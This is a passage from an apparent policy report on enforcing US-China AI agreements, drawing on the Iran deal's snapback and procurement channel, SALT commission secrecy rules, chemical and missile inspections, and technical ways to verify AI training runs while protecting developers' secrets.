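The advisory board was to have three members, one named by each side in the dispute and one independent, and would give a non-binding opinion. The commission and the ministers could each extend their review only by consensus, so the accused party could not prolong the talks by itself. If the complaint was still unresolved after 35 days and the complaining participant considered the breach significant, it could stop carrying out some or all of its commitments. It could also start snapback by notifying the Security Council.

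Normally, the Council has to adopt a resolution to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Council instead had to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned if it did not adopt one within 30 days. A veto by the United States, Britain or France would therefore bring sanctions back. The other members could not avoid a vote by staying silent, because the Council's president had to propose the resolution if nobody else did within ten days. The complaining state could stop the process during the 30 days by reporting that the parties had resolved the matter.

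Any state in the deal could formally use snapback, including Iran. But if Iran had complained to the Council that the Americans were withholding sanctions relief, the process would have restored sanctions on Iran. Iran's practical remedy was to stop complying, and it announced in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so. Snapback was therefore more useful as a threat than when carried out, because carrying it out would probably end the deal.

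Iran took a complaint to the commission in December 2016, after the US Congress voted to extend the Iran Sanctions Act for ten years. The *Press release on behalf of the Joint Commission of the JCPOA* (2017) confirms that the members met on 10 January in response. The meeting produced a statement recognising a US assurance that the extension would not violate the deal, according to *JCPOA Joint Commission Meeting Concludes with Press Release* from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, and that assurance held for sixteen months.

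### After the American withdrawal

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. The other members carried on, but the commission had no way to restore the sanctions relief Iran had lost. The three European states say Iran began breaching the deal in 2019, and they started the dispute procedure in January 2020. Iran called its steps a lawful response to the American withdrawal. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites IAEA findings that Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent and built a stockpile nearly fifty times the limit.

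By the second half of 2024 the commission had stopped meeting, and its members argued in public instead. Frazier's report describes six letters that the European states, Iran and Russia sent to the Security Council within two weeks, in which each side accused the other of breaking the deal.

The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the option of snapback would have expired with it. In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war, during which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Talks in August produced no agreement. On 28 August France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach. The 30-day period ended on 27 September without a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the UN Secretariat informed member states that the old resolutions applied again.

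Iran and Russia raised two legal objections to snapback. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use it by breaking the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. They also argued that the 2020 dispute procedure had never properly begun or been completed. Russia pointed out that the Joint Commission had never decided to start it. The Europeans replied that the EU coordinator had confirmed the start on the day they triggered the procedure.

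The deal's text favours the Europeans on Russia's point, because it let a single participant refer a complaint without the commission's agreement. But neither the deal nor the resolution specifies whether a participant that has stopped performing keeps its right to complain, or who decides whether the earlier stages are complete. An AI agreement with similar time limits should cover both points, and it should probably not leave that decision to a coordinator who is also a party.

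The dispute was still open in December 2025. The three European states regarded the old sanctions as legally binding again, while China, Russia and Iran considered the snapback void and the resolution expired. The snapback procedure had prevented a veto, but it could not make China and Russia, both permanent members of the Council, treat the sanctions as valid.

### An approved channel for AI chips

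A channel like the one for Iran could also control sales of AI chips, although this is an inference from a much smaller trade. Suppose a cloud company in a Gulf state wanted to buy 20,000 advanced chips from an American designer. The seller would apply to the US Commerce Department, and the American government would send the commission a proposal listing the number and type of chips, the data centre, the buyer and the intended use. The buyer's government would sign the end-use certificate. Commission members would then have a few weeks to object.

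After delivery, an inspector could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with those in the proposal. That would show where the chips were, but not who was using them, because a data centre in the Gulf can rent its chips over the internet to a developer anywhere. So the commission would need the names of the data centre's large customers as well as its address.

Checking how the chips are used would be harder still. A company could buy chips to run an existing medical model and start training a new model on them the next day, without moving any equipment. At the speeds assumed earlier, 20,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. Under the Iranian channel, a government might have to submit its proposal again if the intended use changed during the review. A chip channel would need to apply that rule after delivery too, so that an operator could not switch to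 large-scale training without new approval. A single visit could not enforce this, so the agreement would need a continuing source of evidence, such as usage records or meters.

Trade volume is another difficulty. The Iranian channel handled 52 proposals in almost nine years. To keep its caseload manageable, a chip channel would have to exempt small orders, and it would have to add together orders from related buyers so that nobody could stay under the threshold by splitting a purchase.

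Members would probably argue most over who could refuse a sale. In the Iranian channel, one objection was usually enough. If an AI club copied that rule, China could block an American sale to the Gulf and the United States could block a Chinese one, so neither would be likely to agree to it. Resolution 2231 also had a milder rule for some goods, including certain equipment for light-water reactors, which required the exporter only to notify the Council. A club could start by requiring notice of all large chip sales, and approval only for the very largest or for sales to states that had not accepted the club's rules.

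Even a strict channel would miss chips that never cross a border. American developers buy from American designers, and Chinese companies make AI chips at home. To enforce a cap on training runs, members would also have to report large domestic deliveries.

### Limits on one state and limits on all

Iran accepted nuclear limits that none of the deal's other participants took on. A channel that covered only chip sales to China would be similar, with China accepting inspections and the United States relaxing its export controls. This arrangement would also be close to the exchange of safety measures for chips that Sheehan wants to keep out of the talks. Beijing would have little reason to see it as a joint safety measure while American developers remained free to train whatever they liked. China also has more bargaining power than Iran had, partly because it has its own chip industry.

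Majority voting would be much harder to accept if the limits were reciprocal, because every member could be inspected. The five-vote rule applied only to sites in Iran, so the other governments could agree to it without exposing their own sites to inspection. In an AI agreement, the same rule could open a data centre in Texas to inspectors. Suppose the members were the United States, China and three American allies, and any three votes could order an inspection. China could expect to lose every contested vote. Adding states closer to China would give the United States the same worry, and requiring both countries to be in the majority would bring back the veto. Giving each member a fixed number of inspections a year that it could use without a vote would avoid the problem for routine cases.

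Snapback would also be hard to copy. It depended on suspended UN sanctions against one country, and no such sanctions exist against the United States or China. If China broke a reciprocal cap on training, the obvious American response would be to stop observing the cap too, which would restart the race both had agreed to restrain.

The two governments could instead use measures they already control. The United States could suspend some chip restrictions, and China could suspend some of its restrictions on rare earth exports. Each could restore its restrictions once a fixed dispute period ended. This would give both sides something to lose, but the American threat would weaken over time. Cutting off Iran's oil sales hurt more the longer it lasted, whereas a Chinese developer that had received chips for two years could keep training models on them after the restrictions returned.

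## Writing the secrecy rules between governments

The SCC's secrecy rule was two sentences long, in paragraph 8 of the regulations that the American and Soviet commissioners signed on 30 May 1973. It required the commission to conduct its proceedings in private and barred it from making them public "except with the express consent of both Commissioners". The two governments later disagreed about how much each could publish on its own, and an AI agreement would need to settle that in its text.

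### How the governments arrived at paragraph 8

The drafters were already concerned about publicity when they first met, on 30 November 1972. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *First Meeting of 'Joint SCC Working Group'* (1972) records that Graybeal wanted two documents, a founding text fit for publication and separate operating rules that the commission could amend itself. His Soviet counterpart, V. V. Smolin, saw no need for periodic meetings when neither side had a question. He also worried that a special meeting would make the public think something had gone wrong. Graybeal replied that regular sessions would make such speculation less likely, and the founding memorandum followed his approach. Smolin's worry proved partly justified before the special session of early 1975, when American publications ran articles about the Soviet "violations" the commission was supposedly going to discuss.

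Paragraph 8 became part of the bargaining over the status of the regulations. On 14 December, Sonnenfeldt told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the regulations were causing problems in Washington, but did not specify the problems (*SALT Guidance Required Before Recess*, 1972). Four days later, Smolin offered to accept paragraph 8 if the Americans gave way on the draft's title and status. Graybeal refused to break up the package, according to the U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972). The memorandum does not quote the paragraph's wording at the time, but it suggests that the Americans were the ones insisting on it.

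The delegations could leave the dispute open because the commission itself would make the final decision on the draft. Raymond Garthoff, an American adviser, reminded the Soviets of this, as the U.S. SALT Delegation (1972) recorded the same day. The chronology in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) shows that the drafters finished the regulations the following May, the day before the commissioners signed them.

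### What the rule left each government free to do

In September 1979 Graybeal explained the paragraph to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed hearing. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had understood from Buchheim that publication needed the consent of both sides. Graybeal answered that the negotiators had made clear that neither commissioner had a veto over the US government. He said the government could publish the commission's results, activities or even proceedings if it thought this was in the national interest.

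The wording gives this reading some support, because the sentence about consent restricts only the commission, which is a joint body. The sentence about privacy fits it less well, since a conversation is hardly private if either participant may publish it.

The Soviet Union seems to have understood the rule more strictly. It complained about the press articles of 1975, particularly those that seemed to have official approval. In February 1978 the United States released a paper on compliance with the SALT I agreements, and the Soviets objected the following month. The Americans replied that they had to keep their public informed. In July 1979 the State Department published a longer account that described the Soviet answers to most U.S. questions and noted that the Soviets had not formally complained about privacy since March 1978.

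The United States published summaries, and the commission survived. But Graybeal listed privacy among the compliance questions that the Soviets had raised, so a dispute about publicity had itself become a matter for the commission. The rule was also harder on the United States, because Soviet officials did not face a free press or a sceptical legislature. China's negotiators would have a similar advantage, although Beijing's side also briefs the media when it wants to, as shown by the commentary on the November round that drew on someone involved in the talks.

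### The case for privacy

Buchheim told the senators that Soviet delegates would tolerate almost any language in confidence, including the word "cheating", but did not take well to it "out in the street". Graybeal argued that confidentiality let the two sides discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a violation and that the agreements were "coming unglued". In *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, Everard reports a similar argument from the Soviet specialist Alexei Arbatov, who thought that misunderstandings over technical details were normal and that privacy kept them from becoming political problems.

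Graybeal's example was the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment against ballistic missiles, but the United States itself interpreted the treaty as allowing radars to take measurements on a test range. The United States raised the matter in the commission, and the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in the prohibited way. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

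Privacy probably made this easier, since the Soviets could stop without appearing to confess. But nobody can show that they would have continued if Washington had accused them publicly. The Reagan years are a rough comparison. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that press allegations of Soviet cheating between 1981 and 1985 further limited the commission's ability to resolve the disputes. But by then the administration was also playing down the commission's role, so publicity was not the only cause.

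Private meetings also help to protect intelligence sources and, in an AI agreement, developers' trade secrets.

### The cost at home

Senators who supported arms control found the secrecy awkward. Charles Percy said they had to form a judgement and then "try to convince our constituents that we are convinced".

A newspaper column showed how hard this could be. Four days before the hearing, Jack Anderson wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had exceeded their limit of 740 submarine missile launchers in August 1975 and had later lied about scrapping older launchers to compensate. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that the first charge was wrong. The Soviets had reported being 23 launchers over 740, but they had already started scrapping 34 older ones in exchange, as SALT I allowed. The column was more accurate about the dismantling deadline that the Soviets missed in 1976.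 Readers could not have known which charge was accurate, because the dismantling procedures were secret at the Soviets' request. The committee published McCrory's answer on 7 November, almost seven weeks after the column.

The secrecy of the rules did more harm here than the secrecy of the talks. People can accept private diplomacy much more easily than an official assurance that a country has obeyed a rule they aren't allowed to read. The secrecy also left the government almost unable to give the public the specific answers Muskie wanted.

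The executive branch tried to make up for this by briefing Congress. The foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees in each chamber received a record of every understanding the commission reached. The records arrived slowly. The Senate committee received the dismantling procedures 51 days after they were signed in July 1974, and an October 1976 supplement after 60 days.

The congressional committees did not receive minutes from the commission's meetings or from the interagency group that prepared the American position. The intelligence committees could read reports on Soviet activity, but when Glenn asked whether they also learned of suspicions the government had decided not to raise, Buchheim knew of no regular arrangement for telling them. Glenn most distrusted the decision not to raise a suspicion. Graybeal's prepared statement suggested working out when and how congressional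 committees should become involved in the process.

### A model rule

Paragraph 8 used one word, "proceedings", for things that need different treatment. A secrecy rule can cover the fact that a meeting took place, what the delegates said, the data they exchanged and the conclusion they reached.

In practice the SCC treated its meetings, discussions, data and conclusions differently. The two sides agreed on press announcements of the start and end of each session and gave notice of the date and place of each meeting. What the delegates said stayed private, apart from the American summaries. There was no separate rule for data. Everard notes that the governments announced when they had reached an agreed statement, a joint text on what a treaty provision means or how it applies, but kept the wording classified. Graybeal supported privacy while an issue was under discussion, but told the senators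 that the results deserved "a second look".

Governments can also keep things secret for little reason. In December 1972 the SALT negotiators drafted a communiqué for the press and a five-point programme for their next talks (U.S. SALT Delegation, *Work Program and Communique*, 1972). They marked the programme as not for publication, though Sonnenfeldt considered it so general that it was "almost meaningless". A good rule would therefore make the commission release its conclusions unless it can justify withholding them.

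The draft below is an inference from this experience. Neither the United States nor China has proposed such a rule.

1. **Meetings.** The commission publishes the dates of its regular sessions in advance. Once a year it publishes the number of extra meetings it has held.
2. **Statements.** For ten years, neither government publishes what the other's delegates said without the other's consent. A government may describe its own concern in public 30 days after raising it in the commission.
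3. **Data.** The government that supplies data decides who else may see it. The other government uses it only to judge compliance.
4. **Conclusions.** Within 30 days, the commission publishes every decision that interprets, changes or waives an obligation, as one agreed text in each official language. It may withhold a technical annex if both commissioners agree, but must disclose that the annex exists. Each year it reports how many questions the parties raised, how many they settled and how many remain open.
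5. **Briefings at home.** Each government gives the other a list of the legislative committees and regulators it will brief. It may tell those committees about any question, including one it has decided not to raise. Regulators receive what they need to carry out a decision. Everyone on the list must keep the same confidences as the delegates.
6. **Allies.** Either government may inform its allies of a conclusion at once. It may pass on data, or the other side's statements, only with the other side's consent.
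7. **Leaks.** A government that learns of a leak informs the other within 24 hours. The two have three days to agree on a public reply, after which either may correct a false report by itself. A leak does not release anyone from the agreement.
8. **Urgent danger.** Either government may warn people, companies or other states of an imminent threat to life or essential services without the other's consent. It informs the other government no later than it issues the warning, and it discloses only what the recipients need to protect themselves.

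The 30-day wait is a compromise. It gives the accused government time to investigate and, if necessary, stop quietly, as the Soviets did with the SA-5 radar. But the SCC could take years over a question, and if a government had to stay silent that long about an AI model, the developer might already have replaced it.

Publishing conclusions would avoid the trouble that the Iran deal's commission caused itself with its private exemptions. Requiring one agreed text would prevent a repeat of what followed the September summit, when two differing lists of results came out. Two versions of a compliance decision would be worse than two lists of summit results, since each government could hold the other to its own version.

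Briefings would never be fully equal. China's legislature does not oversee its negotiators as Congress does, so a duty to brief legislators would in practice bind only the United States. Letting each government draw up its own briefing list would avoid this problem. Both lists would need to include regulators, because a decision on how to count FLOP has no effect until developers hear about it. In a small-group agreement, all members would receive the statements and data, and the rule on allies would apply to states outside the group.

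The provision for urgent danger is the one most likely to make a government less candid. Suppose Chinese delegates told the commission that thieves had copied the weights of a model able to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The United States would want to warn hospitals that day. If Beijing expected the warning to name the Chinese developer, it might not report the next incident. The provision therefore limits what a warning can include. A hospital needs to know which systems to disconnect, but usually doesn't need to know whose model it was or who reported the theft. A public warning could also show attackers where to look, so the government should first warn those who can fix the flaw.

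### Whether AI makes secrecy harder to defend

The risk that private talks about AI pose to other countries does not by itself justify a more open rule than the SCC had. If the two governments quietly agreed to overlook a dangerous training run, the consequences could reach countries that had no seat in the commission and did not know about the decision. But a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would also have killed people in many countries that the SCC never consulted.

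A better reason is that people can do more with information about AI. A citizen who learned in 1975 about an odd Soviet radar could do little except write to a senator, but a hospital in Kenya that learns of a fault in a model it uses can switch the model off. Outsiders can also check some of the facts. University researchers can test a publicly available model and may find that the commission's explanation of an incident is wrong, though they could not do this with an unreleased model or a closed data centre.

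States outside the agreement would also have a commercial reason to be suspicious. The United States and China compete with everyone else who develops AI, so a secret exemption for an American or Chinese developer could look like an attempt to protect the two countries' lead. A published waiver would still annoy those states, but they could see its terms and ask for the same.

These points are compatible with keeping the discussions themselves private. Delegates who expected their words to be published would bring prepared speeches, and third states would learn little from those. The argument for openness is strongest for conclusions and urgent dangers.

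Requiring an AI commission to publish its decisions also has a drawback, because the two governments might instead settle embarrassing questions between their leaders' offices and write nothing down. Washington and Moscow used a "back channel" between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alongside the SCC, and Graybeal wanted such contacts to support the commission rather than replace it. The yearly count of open questions would discourage private settlements a little, because someone would have to explain why a question had disappeared without a decision.

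## Protecting AI developers' secrets and giving developers a role

Paragraph 8 of the SCC's regulations bound officials, but many of the sensitive facts an AI commission would discuss belong to private companies. A leak could also do more damage than one from missile talks. An American inspector who glimpsed the inside of a Soviet missile learned something about its design, but the United States would still have needed factories and years of testing to build one. Copied model weights are ready to use, and anyone with chips who learns a new training method can try it the same week.

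Model weights are computer files, so guards who control storage devices and network connections have a fair chance of keeping them in the building. Methods are harder to protect because a method may take only one sentence to explain, and an inspector can memorize it. Developers will therefore care who reads their code as well as what leaves the site.

### Soviet inspectors at a Utah rocket plant

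Under the INF Treaty, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants. This monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The American plant was Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The Federation of American Scientists, which hosts a history of the US inspection agency, says the plant was included for reciprocity, because the Americans wanted to monitor the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. But Hercules was a private company, and the plant was still making other motors. It was the only American defence plant under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

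The company and the agency had about five months to prepare. They put a two-mile double fence around the 185-acre site and trained all employees and senior managers on the treaty and security. The Federation of American Scientists records that General Lajoie, the agency's head, praised the company's cooperation after a difficult start. He promised the local press that American escorts would make sure the Soviets did "what they have to, but no more".

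The inspectors watched the exits and walked the fence. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week. Any vehicle large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II had to take a specially built road past the Soviet post. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors there used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They had no right to examine smaller cargo further. The rule protected Hercules well because the inspectors needed to know only the size of a rocket motor, which was not much of a secret.

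The treaty's inspection protocol, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, required the escorts to include people from the plant. It also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned, even after they left the job, without the inspecting country's permission. Moscow could therefore let a Soviet inspector talk about Hercules without the consent of Washington or the company. An AI agreement should instead require the inspected government to consent to any disclosure, and to consult the developer before deciding.

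The Americans had a harder task at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and also made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked too alike to tell apart from outside, so the Americans installed an X-ray system called CargoScan. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside a closed railcar, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. In February 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of the system's magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. Eight days later they removed the railcar unscanned, although they opened the missile's canister for inspection. Two more railcars also left without a scan.

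Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments then sent experts to the plant, including the Pentagon's representative to the Special Verification Commission. In five days there, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the system. The Americans were scanning railcars by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Involving the foreign ministers was unusual. The team leaders at Magna settled minor matters in weekly meetings, while larger ones from Votkinsk went to the two governments and then to the commission, according to the federation. An AI commission could work the same way, with developers' engineers present at the site meetings.

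The measuring rod would be harder to copy for AI, because a model can leave a data centre through a cable and the outside of a chip doesn't show what it is computing. Scher and colleagues note that monitoring power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter could give clues, but they think reasonable assurance would probably require checks inside.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) go inside commercial plants. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what they may learn. They can ask only for information they need, and they may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements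 that last until five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its sites. Guidance from the OPCW (2008) includes possible damage to a commercial firm as a factor in grading a document's sensitivity.

The convention also provides for managed access, meaning inspection rules that let a site hide secrets unrelated to compliance. A plant can cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random. It must still demonstrate compliance, so if it closes off a room, it has to offer the inspectors other evidence. Managed access would help protect secrets in an AI developer's offices but much less in its data centre, where inspectors need to check the computers themselves.

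The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) added domestic protection. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can obtain a company's confidential information through a freedom-of-information request. If the government wants to publish it in the national interest, it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections. An official or OPCW employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the United States deny entry to foreigners who traffic in such information and to senior officers of firms involved in a leak. An AI law could use this entry ban against a rival developer that hired an inspector for what the inspector knew.

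The annex also states that the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak secrets. An American company can sue its own government for property lost through an inspector's actions, under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*. A court could put a price on a stolen chemical process, but it would have more trouble with a leading AI model, which might be worth billions of dollars and could lose that value within a year as better models came out. Compensation also would not remove copies of a stolen model.

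An AI law would also need its own definition of a company secret. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations includes research data, prices, personnel data and chemical structures. For AI, the list should at least include model weights, training code, the mixture of training data and the results of failed experiments, which can save a competitor a lot of money.

### The drug industry and the failed biological weapons protocol

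The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories, including those of drug companies. PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations of a specific suspicion, with strong safeguards against frivolous requests.

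The industry had good reason to worry, because a company's most valuable property might be a microbe engineered to produce a drug, and a competitor might be able to grow the whole strain from a few living cells on an inspector's swab. This is the closest arms control has come to the problem of protecting model weights, since anyone who copies the weights also has the working product.

The draft included a confidentiality article, on which negotiators had largely agreed, that repeated the chemical convention's principles of minimum information and the least intrusive inspection. The final text also let the host government decide much of the access during routine visits. The United States still rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and company secrets at risk while doing little to catch cheats.

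The drug industry was only one cause, as the government also wanted to protect its own biodefence work. But each concession to industry made visits less useful for finding weapons, which weakened the case for accepting any risk. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if developers removed so much from an inspection that the remaining evidence satisfied nobody.

The American chemical industry had taken the opposite course. Its association advised the negotiators, companies hosted trial inspections, and the industry lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It had a commercial reason to do so, since the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests access to advanced chips as the equivalent incentive for AI developers. Trial inspections would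 probably matter as much, because a developer that has hosted one can object to particular procedures instead of to inspections in general.

### Showing only a yes or no

Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on a stricter form of protection called an information barrier. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. The barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed thresholds and displays only a yes or no.

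Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices for plutonium from weapons. The device would check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether it exceeded an agreed minimum amount. Britain and Norway later built a prototype that showed its result as a red or green light.

The difficulty is deciding who makes the device, because the host country fears that the inspectors will hide a recorder in it and the inspectors fear that the host will rig the light to show green. One remedy is to build several copies together, pick one at random for the measurement and let the inspectors take another apart. The host keeps the copy used on the warhead. This works only if the device is simple enough for both sides to understand fully, and no arms control treaty has yet relied on such a device to verify warheads. A computer that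 checked AI training would be far more complicated.

### Checking a training run without taking its secrets

Suppose an American developer declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP under an agreement that caps runs at twice that size. Chinese inspectors want to verify the declaration, and the developer wants to show them as little else as possible.

The simplest check is to let inspectors read the records on site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report must include all training code, all training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the agreement's technical body get supervised access to the data, but the site logs what they open and they may not remove data or storage devices. However, the technical body may also ask for the final model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights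 saved during training. The developer would then have to send its most valuable files to an international organisation. A commission could drop that provision and have inspectors test the model on a sealed machine at the developer's site.

On-site review needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. The weakness is that inspectors remember what they see. Even if guards searched everyone leaving the site, a good engineer who spent a week with the code would learn a lot.

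For an ordinary language model, inspectors may not need to read much code to estimate the size of a run. A common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. (If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula counts only those.) The developer could therefore disclose two numbers instead of its methods. They are commercially sensitive too, but much less so than the code. The inspectors would still need to know that the numbers were true.

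Hardware attestation could provide some of that evidence. A chip with this feature holds a secret key that its owner should not be able to read. When the chip starts a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with the key. An inspector can compare this hash with the declared program's hash without seeing the program. Someone must first check, however, that the declared program does what the developer claims.

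Some AI chips already have such features, but they were designed to protect cloud customers, not to check treaties between rival states. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could forge its reports. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms strong enough to use against a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker versions would take months. In 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

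Separate devices could do part of the job on existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Both sides would vet the taps. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security device in less than two years. Baker and colleagues still listed designing the taps, or finding suitable existing ones, as an open problem.

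The third method is to repeat samples of the work:

1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file immediately, so that it cannot rewrite the record later.
2. When the run is over, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from the start of an interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
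4. The computer reports only whether the two match and how much computation the interval took.
5. The inspectors add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the site's chips could have done in that time. The gap has to be too small to hide a forbidden run.

The inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the developer divided it into 10,000 equal intervals and falsified 5 per cent of them. If the inspectors repeated 60, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 trusted chips could repeat those 60 intervals in about 17 days. But this would not detect a second run that the developer never declared, which is why the last step also matters.

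Checking the result is difficult because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an honest repetition may not match exactly. Inspectors have to allow some difference, which a cheat could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial repetition. The trusted computer raises the same fears as a warhead information barrier, because it would hold the developer's weights while it worked. It would have to stay at the developer's site, under joint guard and with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart call such jointly trusted equipment "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say it still has to be built.

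A cruder method is closer to the measuring rod at Magna. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they would not need the code. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology. The method would suit data centres that are supposed to run existing models, but not those where the agreement allows training.

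An early AI commission could therefore use on-site review and slow connections while the two governments piloted attestation and repeated training. It should be careful about exempting military data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but they concede that this might look unfair. A developer with military contracts would also have a reason to put its largest training runs where inspections were lightest.

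### How developers could take part

Both governments would need help from developers, because few officials know how a large training run works. At Votkinsk, a private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors. On the Soviet side, the head of the Votkinsk plant joined the first planning visit to Magna. AI developers could likewise send engineers as advisers to their government's delegation.

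The conflict of interest would be much more serious than it was for Hughes. If an American developer's engineer helped review a Chinese model, they might learn what their employer would most like to know. They could also encourage the delegation to pursue weak suspicions against a competitor. A sensible rule would let developers' staff explain their own company's work and escort inspectors at their own sites, but exclude them when the delegation studied foreign data. The delegation would then need independent experts, perhaps from universities or government laboratories, who agreed not to work for a developer for some years afterwards.

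Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies deal mainly with a national authority, a government office that collects their reports and passes on what the OPCW needs. Belfield proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers would report large training runs, security measures and test results to their own government, and an international agency would monitor the national systems. Auditors could receive anonymous reports on how data centres were used.

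This would reduce the number of foreigners who see a company's secrets, but it would give the company little anonymity. Belfield expects regulation to focus on only five to ten companies, so a report of an unusually large run in one country might immediately identify the developer. The national authority might also want to protect a company its government considers important to the AI race. Inspectors from the other side would still have to check some reports at the source.

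American law could limit how the authority gets companies to cooperate. Belfield suggests making a company's access to large numbers of chips conditional on compliance. But the chemical weapons law bars the government from requiring anyone to give up constitutional rights in return for a contract or other benefit. If Congress copied that section for AI, a developer might argue that the government could not demand consent to searches in exchange for a chip licence.

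An industry panel would help with general questions about measuring and reporting training runs. It would also bring competitors together to discuss limits on their output, which creates a serious risk under competition law. Even a safety rule could harm smaller companies if the panel designed a reporting system that only the largest could afford. The governments could reduce the legal risk by setting the agenda, attending every meeting and keeping prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion. One possible model is the US Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision.

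Publicly traded companies also have duties to investors. American rules generally give them four business days to report a cyberattack after they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay the report if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. A theft of model weights might qualify for a delay, but a commission's question about an oversized training run would not. The secrecy rule sketched earlier would bar a government from making its concern public for 30 days, but the company might have to tell investors sooner, particularly if it was about to sell shares. The agreement should therefore let a company make legally required disclosures, as long as it notifies its government in advance and withholds what the delegates said. Anyone who knew about the case would also have to avoid trading the company's shares.

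Many Chinese developers are private companies that compete fiercely with each other, but China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. American developers would therefore assume that anything a Chinese company's adviser learned could reach the Chinese state. The Chinese government has similar grounds for suspicion, because American developers work with US security agencies.

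American and Chinese developers would also have unequal protection against their own governments. An American company could go to court over an unlawful search or a leak, while a Chinese company would find it much harder to challenge Beijing. Copying the chemical weapons law in both countries would not remove that difference. The agreement could instead require a government whose inspectors leaked a secret to compensate the other government, which would have to pass the money on to the developer. This would give each government a financial reason to choose its inspectors carefully, but neither side has proposed it, and proving who leaked a secret would often be difficult.

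## Gathering evidence without the other side's help

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about, so if a government built one in secret, the other side would first have to find it. The SCC relied entirely on evidence that each side gathered by itself, because the 1972 agreements provided for no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with satellites and other NTM, then raised some of what they had seen at the SCC's meetings in Geneva.

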